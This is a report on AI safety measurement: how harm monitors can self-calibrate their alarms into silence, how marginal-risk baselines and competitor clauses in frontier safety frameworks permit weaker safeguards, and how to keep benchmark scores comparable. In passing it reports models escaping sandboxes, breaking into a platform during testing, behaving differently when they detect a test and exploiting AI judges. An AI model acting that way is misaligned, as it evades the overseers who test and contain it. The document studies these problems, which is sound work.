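The proof needs no assumption about how the data change. If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so a miss is impossible and αₜ must rise. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and αₜ must fall. Since αₜ can't go far outside this range, the miss rate must approach the target in the long run. With the values above and a starting level of 10%, the bound is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target.

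A larger γ lets the method adapt faster but makes the sets fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès tested their choice of γ on forecasts of stock price volatility. It worked well for all 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed.

Later work addresses this slow adaptation. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates past errors so the prediction sets adapt sooner. Its long-run guarantee is unchanged because it still depends only on the sequence of hits and misses.

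The guarantee covers how often the method misses, not how much harm it prevents. It counts a trivial miss and a disastrous one equally, and it allows misses to cluster in the cases that matter most. It also holds for useless forecasts. For example, a method that gave a set containing every answer nine times out of ten, and an empty set the tenth time, would miss exactly 10% of the time.

The update also requires the true answer after each step. For a monitor, that means knowing whether each item was harmful, which is usually what the operator is trying to find out. A monitor without labels can track its own alarms instead:

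τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + η × (alarmₜ − α)

Here alarmₜ is 1 if the monitor flags the item and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. Each alarm raises the threshold, and each step without one lowers it slightly. Atarmla (2026) analyses this rule in *The Price of Self-Calibration*. Adding up the updates shows that the number of alarms beyond the target equals the net rise in the threshold divided by η.

In the worked example, the threshold must rise from 2.33 to 3.85 before the alarm rate returns to 1%. With η = 0.05, this takes about 30 extra alarms. After that, the rate stays near 1%, even though 5% of the traffic is still harmful. A fixed threshold would produce about 37 extra alarms in every 1,000 items for as long as the harmful traffic continued.

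Atarmla argues that the steady alarm rate is no more evidence of safety than a balanced ledger is proof that nobody stole anything. The rule is still useful for keeping reviewers' workload steady, provided the operator measures harm another way.

### Three anchors for a monitor

The operator uses a set of verified harmless examples as the reference for the false-positive rate. The operator can add examples from new users and languages, but only after someone has checked them, so the set can reflect legitimate changes without including examples known to be harmful.

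The operator may only need to check the flagged items before recalibrating. Suppose the operator in the worked example has 100,000 items, of which 5,000 are harmful, and removes the 3,750 that reviewers have confirmed as harmful. The other 1,250 harmful items stay in the calibration set, but they score below the old threshold, so the new threshold is almost the same and recall stays at 75%. If the operator instead removes every flagged item without checking, this also removes the highest-scoring harmless items. The new threshold would then be lower and flag 1.7% of harmless items instead of 1%, and repeating the procedure would lower it further. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* proposes labelling only the suspected outliers, and finds that this helps most when the target false-positive rate is low and the set contains few outliers.

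Narayanan and Nagaraj require people to review at least 10% of the baseline records. That is a weak check for rare problems, because if 5 of 500 records are bad, a random review of 50 has about a 59% chance of missing all 5. Narayanan and Nagaraj also require operators to suspend an agent and rebuild its baseline whenever the underlying model changes version.

The operator can measure recall by regularly sending the monitor planted examples known to be harmful and counting how many it flags. A harmless set can't be used for this. If recall falls from 75% to 20%, the expected number of alarms from 20 planted cases drops from 15 to 4, however much harm the real traffic contains. Smaller declines take more cases to detect. With about 300 cases, a fall from 75% to 70% amounts to two standard errors. The operator also has to keep the planted cases out of the calibration data, because including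 them would raise the threshold.

Planted cases cover only the kinds of harm someone thought to include. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, MTK caught 96% of one category of attack and 3% of another at the same threshold. An average over planted cases therefore depends heavily on the mix of categories, and it is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches a category missing from the planted cases.

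Human labels on real traffic can reveal harm that nobody anticipated, as long as reviewers also examine items the monitor did not flag. If the operator in the worked example has reset the threshold, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain about 40 harmful ones. Before the rise in harm, it would usually have contained none. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks the share of all comments that are toxic but missed, because this share can rise while the text as a whole changes little. It suggests using delayed reviews when immediate labels are unavailable.

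The disadvantages are the number of labels needed and the delay. After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu's system needed a median of 600 labels to complete a repair, and an AI judge supplied them rather than people. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a limited number of human labels with labels from another model, while keeping false alarms below a target rate. In one test on a question-answering model, the true error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and an alternative method did so at step 530.

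## Judging a new model's risk against earlier or rival models

A company deciding whether to release a model can't check the model's risk against labelled examples, as a monitor's operator can. The worst harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are too rare to count. Many developers therefore ask how much a model adds to the danger that already exists, and the answer depends on what they include in that danger.

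### One model, several baselines

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several possible baselines, including the technology of an earlier year, the company's own last model and a competitor's model. The table uses invented numbers for the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in a given year.

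| Baseline | Risk without the new model | Risk with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| Only the AI models of 2023 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.8 points |
| The company's last model | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 points |
| A rival's equally capable model, released without safeguards | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 points |

A company that allows up to 0.5 points per release would reject this model under the first two baselines and approve it under the others, although the model and its safeguards are the same in every row.

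Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort the baselines for judging a new model's risk into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga found developers' safety policies inconsistent about which baseline applies.

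With a post-AI baseline, each release becomes part of the reference for the next one. Chen and Alaga warn that every model may then look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each release adds 0.3 points of risk. Every release stays under the limit of 0.5 points, but the total rises by 6 points a year. The 10% ratchet worked the same way, except that here no single company takes all the steps or sees the total.

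In a 2026 online dispute about marginal risk, one critic added that limiting how much risk each release can add rewards smaller steps. Three releases that add 0.3 points each would all pass where a single release that adds 0.9 points would fail. The critic noted that limiting the rate of increase would close this loophole, but had not seen anyone propose it.

A pre-AI baseline does not change, but it captures only some of this growth in risk. Comparing the newest model with 2023 technology will show a rise in risk that comes from each model being more capable than the last. It can miss a rise that comes from having more models of the same kind, because each can pass the comparison on its own. Chen and Alaga therefore recommend that developers not only name the baseline but also disclose more about what drives the risk and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

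The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes the same choice in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) but leaves it open. It contrasts static standards, which are set once and never adjusted, with marginal assessments, which compare a model's risk with whatever is already possible. Static standards are clear and consistent, but they could hold back a developer whose rivals take fewer precautions, and they don't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. Marginal assessments account for such changes but allow what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up.

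### How the comparator changes the impression

The model used for comparison also affects how a single test result looks. Suppose a company tests a new model in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other files and systems, and the model uses outside files in 3% of scenarios. The rate was 3.2% for a model the company released a few months earlier and 30% for an older one.

| Comparator | Its rate | Result for the new model |
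|---|---|---|
| The older model | 30% | 90% lower |
| The recent model | 3.2% | 6% lower |
| A model that always stays inside | 0% | leaves in about 1 scenario in 33 |

The first row shows a large improvement and the second almost none. A few dozen scenarios would be enough to establish the difference from the older model, but the company would need about 60,000 per model for the difference from the recent one to reach two standard errors. Without a test of that size, it is best to treat the new and recent models as equal. The comparison with the older model helps show whether a known problem has shrunk, but an engineer deciding how strong the sandbox should be needs the 3% figure itself.

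Models may also differ in how they respond to being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes behaviour. In the sandbox example, an effect of even one percentage point would be five times the gap between the new model and the recent one.

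A comparison between models can also miss a change in absolute risk. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company was less certain than before because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Such incidents can raise the estimate for old and new models alike, so a comparison between them may show no change.

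Absolute risk ratings also depend on comparisons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's new ones. It also relies on alignment tests, monitoring and limits to the models' covert abilities. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) labels the corresponding part of the next system card an update "as a delta", meaning a change from the previous assessment. Updating this way saves work and shows what is new, but it carries over any error in the earlier assessment.

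### What the companies' clauses allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, documents that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to the risk from competitors' models, and three contained fairly specific clauses on it.

| Company and version | When it may lower its safeguards | Conditions |
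|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Rigorously confirm this; find no meaningful increase in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it |
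| Google, September 2025 | A model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Applies to the security level, meaning protection of the model against theft |

The Frontier Model Forum adds that Anthropic had promised to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader clause appeared in October 2024.

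Microsoft and Amazon measure how much a model helps an attacker beyond tools that are already available. Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, among those tools. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. Under a literal reading, if two companies release models that are each sufficient for an attack, neither model reaches the threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

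### The frameworks since then

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The clause about competitors was an exception to that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains the general commitment, which makes the exception unnecessary.

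Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to promise that it will follow the industry recommendations if others don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

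Some of Anthropic's plans set a minimum that doesn't depend on what rivals do. For models that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its current protections, including filters at least as robust as its first generation. For AI that could automate research, it promises a list of security and monitoring projects, but only recommends a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely.

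The new policy also limits how quietly Anthropic can rely on a comparison. Its regular risk reports have to analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat, and to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where the company's own contribution is small. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because others pose it anyway, the report must also explain

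- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its rivals, and how this affected the decision
- the benefits of continuing
- its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

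An appendix contains commitments that use rivals to raise Anthropic's standard. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. But if Anthropic is not clearly ahead and even one of these competitors can't make the argument, neither promise to delay applies. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Amodei (2026) announced a voluntary delay in training the next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

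These promises may not have come into force yet. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The threshold can also be reached if the pace of AI progress doubles. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this means double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to research, not double what the pace would now be without AI.

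Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it. Research then moves twice as fast as it would without the tools but no faster than before, so it doesn't cross Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of the past pace. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives no sign of runaway acceleration, which is sensible while the shortage lasts. When the shortage ends, the pace doubles at once. Anthropic would get advance warning from the threshold only if it had foreseen this, because an expected doubling also crosses it.

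OpenAI's changes had less to do with competitors. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal compliance and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, remained the foundation. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it did so because its Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks and an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

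On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate the model Critical. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for OpenAI's new practices as work in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026. If it has not, the April 2025 clause still applies.

Google had narrowed its position earlier. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In the September 2025 version, Google dropped this sentence but kept the clause on security levels and its argument that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

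### Testing the case for lowering safeguards

The clauses share an argument, which needs three premises:

1. The company can tell that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards.
2. People who want to cause harm would use the rival's model if the company's model refused.
3. The harm does not grow with the number of people using unsafe models, or with the number of such models.

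If all three are true, the company's safeguards prevent nothing, and removing them leaves the total risk unchanged.

Developers have trouble assessing even their own models, and they have worse information about their rivals' models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Williams and colleagues point out that published results may exaggerate a model's abilities and that companies keep some safeguards secret. Safeguards can also differ between customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations need approval to use Mythos. A competitor who tested only Mythos would underestimate the protection most users encounter.

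A company can trigger such a clause by misjudging a single rival. Suppose it watches six rivals, all adequately protected, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one is not. If the errors are independent, it has a 47% chance of misjudging at least one. Commercial pressure makes this error more likely than mistaking an inadequately protected rival for an adequately protected one.

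The premise is much more likely to hold for open-weight models, because anyone can test them and users can remove their safeguards. Developers have also begun to evaluate each other's models directly, which could make the comparison more reliable for closed models.

A rival's less protected model makes a company's own safeguards redundant only if nearly all would-be attackers would switch to it. Some may not know which model is the least protected, or may find that model harder to use. For instance, an open model can require computing equipment that a web service does not. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, 70 of them would find and use the rival's model, and the other 30 would try only the company's more familiar one. If the company removes its safeguards, the number who get help rises from 70 to 100.

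Switching matters less for theft. If an equally capable model is free to download, a thief gains little by stealing another, so expensive security mainly protects the company's business. Google's clause, which covers roughly this case, is the most convincing of the three.

The number of accidents grows with the number of users. Suppose a careless company's chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year through bad medical advice, while a careful company's chatbot, which has stronger safeguards, harms one in ten million. If the careless company has 10 million users and the careful one has 100 million, each harms 10 people a year. If the careful company then weakens its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises from 20 to 110. The existence of an equally risky chatbot does not protect the company's users from bad advice.

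Misuse can grow with the number of models, because an attacker can combine the strengths of several. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double the risk, and escaped systems might also help one another. The doubling assumes the failures are independent. If the companies that built the models use the same flawed training method, both models may fail together, and the second adds less risk.

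Participants in the online dispute worked through a more extreme case. They supposed that each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and that the first such system has a 90% chance of being misaligned and doing so.

| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
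| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points. These contributions add up to less than 9 points, but if all three withdrew, the risk would fall by 89 points. The critic who had started the dispute conceded that an earlier estimate, which attributed a third of the total risk to each developer, was too simple. That estimate is close to correct when the risks are small. If three independent developers each pose a 1% risk, the total is 2.97% and the last one adds 0.98 points. One company's marginal risk is therefore a tiny fraction of the total mainly when the total is already very high.

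Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure there. Some courts would still hold every mine liable. An AI company that had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards might find it particularly hard to defend itself.

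### One defector or many small steps

Even if each company assesses the risk accurately, the clauses can erode safety in two ways, one of them sudden. Suppose six companies each receive 100 dangerous requests a month and block 99% of them, so that 6 get through in total. If one company then releases a model that blocks only 20%, the total rises to 85. If the other five respond by blocking only 21%, the total reaches 475.

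At 21%, all five still satisfy OpenAI's condition of being more protective than the defector, which allows a company to become almost as bad as the defector. OpenAI also requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, which would forbid the change if nobody switches between models. But a company that believes every attacker would have gone to the defector anyway will find no increase. The strength of the clause therefore depends on an estimate of how many attackers would switch, which is among the hardest estimates to make. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

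Risk can accumulate slowly without any company defecting. If ten companies each raise the risk by one percentage point, each can reasonably call its own contribution small, but the total rises by about ten points. A sudden collapse begins with an event that people can notice, and OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment it makes. A company can also stop its own part in a collapse by refusing to follow the defector. Slow accumulation has no such event to notice or announce, so only someone who adds up the risk across companies can detect it. Williams and colleagues consider both patterns plausible unless a regulator or similar body monitors the total.

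### Why companies compare at all

Williams and colleagues criticise the competitor clauses but still call marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Nobody has good data on how often AI causes catastrophes, so an estimate that a model carries an absolute risk of 0.1% rests largely on judgement. But an experiment can test whether the model gives more help with a dangerous task than a search engine does.

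*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for ordinary AI systems. Before an organisation replaces an existing process, it should check that the new system adds no risk. But the correct answers needed to score either one may be expensive, delayed or unknowable, and people often regard the old process as safe merely by convention. The paper therefore proposes comparing the two directly. This works well for a replacement, because the old process's risk ends when the new system takes over. But a competitor's model stays on the market, so an equally risky new model adds to the total risk.

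Safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges in its September system card that the filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless requests. If a filter stops a biologist from getting help with a vaccine while an attacker can get the same information from a free model, it does harm without preventing any. A rule that ignores other models would keep that filter in place forever.

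A developer might also defend its participation by arguing that its presence improves the odds of a good outcome. One participant in the online dispute objected that people who build advanced AI at safety-minded companies rely on this belief, not on their marginal risk being small. The critic replied that the target was institutions' use of marginal risk, not anyone's personal reasons. The two justifications should be kept separate because they require different evidence. A company that claims to improve the odds has to show a benefit, such as safety research that others adopt. Anthropic's policy calls for an account of such benefits, but the company judges them itself, subject to any external review.

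More fundamentally, the critic objected that the calculation takes rivals' behaviour as given. If each company treats the others' recklessness as fixed, none has a reason to seek an agreement that would make them all safer. Anthropic's commitments to match careful competitors partly address this objection, because a rival that invests in visible safety gets something in return.

### Comparing with a system known to be safe

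Other industries avoid this problem by choosing a better comparator for their relative standards. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If the best existing railway has one fatal accident per 100 million journeys and a careless operator has ten, GAMAB limits a new railway to one, while a competitor clause would let it approach ten. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

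GAMAB limits the danger of each system but not the total danger. A second railway that is as safe as the first and carries as many people meets the standard, yet it doubles the number of accidents. Society accepts this because the accident rate is low and the journeys are useful. The principle is less reassuring when the best existing systems are dangerous, which may be the case for advanced AI.

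The European Union also uses a safe comparator in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, such a model can skip independent external evaluation, but only if the reference model has already been shown to comply with the code. The developer has to show that the two models have comparable benchmark results and are closely similar in other respects. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer need not publish summaries of its safety framework and report for such a model.

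A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a company that trains three models at once. If the company demonstrates that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet, it can rely on the Opus result for Sonnet too. This saves effort without lowering the standard. The comparison needs detailed information that a company usually has only about its own models, so it will seldom involve a competitor's model.

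The European rules allow comparisons with competitors in one area. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing a company to judge its security measures, which protect a model from theft, relative to open models. They find it less clear whether a company may do the same for safety measures, which prevent harmful behaviour and misuse. The argument for lowering safeguards is also stronger for security. Protecting a model from theft achieves little once an equally capable one is free to download, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice harms its own users whatever else is available.

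## Keeping scores comparable when tests, judges and comparison groups change

When evaluators compare a new model with an earlier one, they assume that both took the same test under the same conditions. But they can rarely keep everything the same for long. They replace questions that have become too easy, switch to a newer AI judge, or lose the people who supplied a human baseline. Each change, though often made for a good reason, moves the reference point, and readers can mistake that shift for a change in the models.

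### Why tests wear out

Once every good model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the remaining differences in their scores mostly reflect chance and errors in the answer key. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that the set was too easy to provide a limit. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR reused this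 task for Mythos 5.2, so the two evaluations shared at least one test.

Test questions can also leak into training data if they appear online with their answers, and a later model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. This makes the test easier even though its wording hasn't changed, so leaving a test alone doesn't keep scores comparable. Tests also need refreshing when models gain new abilities, since a test of single replies can't measure how well an agent manages a week-long project.

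### Common questions

Exam boards have the same problem every year, because they can't reuse last year's test and can't make the new one exactly as hard. They solve this by equating, which means putting scores from different versions of a test on one scale. They often do this by including some of the same questions in both versions. *AI Measurement Science* argues that AI evaluation needs such methods, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test.

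Suppose an old model took the old test and a new model took the new one, with these results:

| Model | Other old questions | Common questions | Other new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 50% | not taken |
| New | not taken | 65% | 60% |

The new model did better than the old one on the questions both took. It seems to have done worse on the questions that only one of them took, but only because the new questions are harder. To estimate how it would have scored on the old questions, we convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and assume that the gap between the two models is the same on every set of questions. On the common questions, the new model is ahead by 0.62. The old model's 70% on the old questions corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, so the new model would have had 0.85 + 0.62 = 1.47, or 81%.

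The link fails if the common questions leak. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one but has memorised the answers to 30% of the common questions. It gets those right and half of the rest, so it scores 30% + 35% = 65% on them. The table would look the same, and the evaluator would report a rise from 70% to 81% even though the model had not improved. The evaluator would also think the new questions are harder than they are, and so would overrate every later model tested on them, including models that never saw the leaked questions.

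The meaning of a common question can also change. A question about the latest version of some software needs a new answer every year. A question that tested a model's memory becomes a test of searching once the model can browse the web.

Checking the common questions one by one helps with both problems. If a third of them jump to near-perfect scores while the others stay where they were, a leak is more likely than a general improvement, and the evaluator can drop those questions and recalculate. This wouldn't catch a leak that raised all the scores by a similar amount. The evaluator also needs enough common questions. The standard error of the gap between the two models is about 15 percentage points with 20 questions, as large as the gap in the example, and about 3.5 points with 400.

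### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks. The link comes from models that have taken several of them. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, one with a slope of 0.08 and the other with a slope of 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on the first and 13 on the second, so equal gains in score can represent very different gains in capability.

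Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models would link too few benchmarks together. The method can compare models that no single benchmark could separate. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two recent reasoning models would both score close to 100% on an easy one. A chain of overlapping benchmarks can place all four on one scale.

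Epoch AI publishes the current version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it says combines 41 benchmarks. Like the rewards in RLHF, the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described keeping these values as new benchmarks were added as only a "rough plan", but the current method still uses them.

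Fixing the scores of two models doesn't keep other models' scores constant. Suppose the fitted gap between the two is 2 units, so that one unit is worth 10 points. A newer model 3 units above GPT-5, which is fixed at 150, then scores 180. If new benchmarks widen the gap between the two fixed models to 2.5 units, one unit is worth only 8 points, and the newer model's score drops to 174 even though the model hasn't changed. Scores from different editions of the index should therefore not go into the same chart. Epoch AI can recalculate all the scores from stored benchmark results, a large advantage over a test that has to be taken again.

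The link is weakest for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think this leads the method to overestimate their difficulty. The link between two collections of tests can also be too weak. Anthropic's own version of the index uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, too few results connect these to the public benchmarks for the two sets of scores to be comparable.

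A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. If Epoch AI added several coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise relative to Gemini models. Even splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

This limitation is probably more serious for alignment tests. A single capability score works as well as it does because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming too. But a model's tendency to flatter users may reveal little about its tendency to hide mistakes. If so, there would be no shared trait to measure by linking tests of the two.

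### A new comparison model

Some benchmarks have no correct answers. Instead, a judge compares the tested model's reply to each prompt with a fixed comparison model's reply and chooses the better one. The score is the tested model's win rate.

The formula for human preferences from the first section, known as the Bradley–Terry model, predicts how a model's win rate changes when the comparison model changes. Suppose the tested model beats the old comparison model 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the new comparison model beats the old one 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. The tested model should then beat the new comparison model with odds of 4 to 3, or about 57% of the time.

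| Model | Win rate against the old comparison model | Win rate against the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 80% | 57% |
| This year's model | 85% | 65% |

Someone who compares last year's published 80% with this year's published 65% will see a 15-point decline, even though the newer model is better.

The first version of AlpacaEval compared models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the second version replaced that model with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The second version also switched to GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the difference between a model's old and new scores reflects both changes.

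Replacing an outdated comparison model with a stronger one can make good models easier to tell apart. Suppose two models beat the old comparison model 97% and 98% of the time. With 800 prompts, that gap is only 1.3 standard errors. Against a stronger comparison model that beats the old one 95% of the time, the same two models would score 63% and 72%, a gap of 3.9 standard errors.

However, converting old scores by formula is risky. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, where the tested model beats the old comparison model 99% of the time, and half are about writing, where it wins 61%. The average is 80%, as before. If the new comparison model beats the old one 75% of the time on both kinds of prompt, the tested model wins 97% of coding prompts against it and 34% of writing prompts. The new average is 66%, but applying the formula to the overall 80% gives 57%, even though the formula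 is exactly right within each category. It is safer to run several older models against both comparison models and publish both sets of scores.

### A new judge

AI judges also change. Providers retire them, and a developer may have to replace one that models in training have learned to exploit, as with the judge confused by extra brackets.

Small differences in a judge's strictness can have large effects when a result depends on a cutoff. Anthropic's measure of test awareness, which cheema describes in detail, uses such a cutoff. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. The 43% reported for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

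Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 36% of them reach the cutoff. If a new judge gave every transcript half a point more, the share would rise to 46%. That 10-point rise is larger than the seven-point increase that Anthropic reported between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A reader therefore needs to know that the judge and its instructions stayed the same before treating the reported increase as real, though this example is not evidence that Anthropic switched judges.

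Of all these changes, a new judge is the easiest to correct for, provided the evaluator has kept the old replies. The new judge can grade them again, and nobody has to run the old model. This shows how far the judges disagree, but not which one is right. For that, people have to label a sample of replies, which gives each judge's recall and false-positive rate. The evaluator can then estimate the true share of bad replies:

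true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For example, an old judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 13.5% of a model's replies. A new judge with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 18.5% of the same replies. Correcting each result for its judge's error rates gives the same true share of 10%.

The correction assumes that a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model. This assumption may fail if the judge gives higher scores to replies in its own style, or if a newer model's errors are harder to spot. The human labels should therefore cover replies from each model in the comparison.

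### People who no longer want to work without AI

Stored replies don't help when the reference is a group of people. To measure how much AI speeds up work, researchers need people who do the same kind of work without it, and these people are becoming harder to find.

METR met this problem in its trials with software developers. The first trial ran from February to June 2025 and had 16 developers, according to Fortune. It found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

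| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

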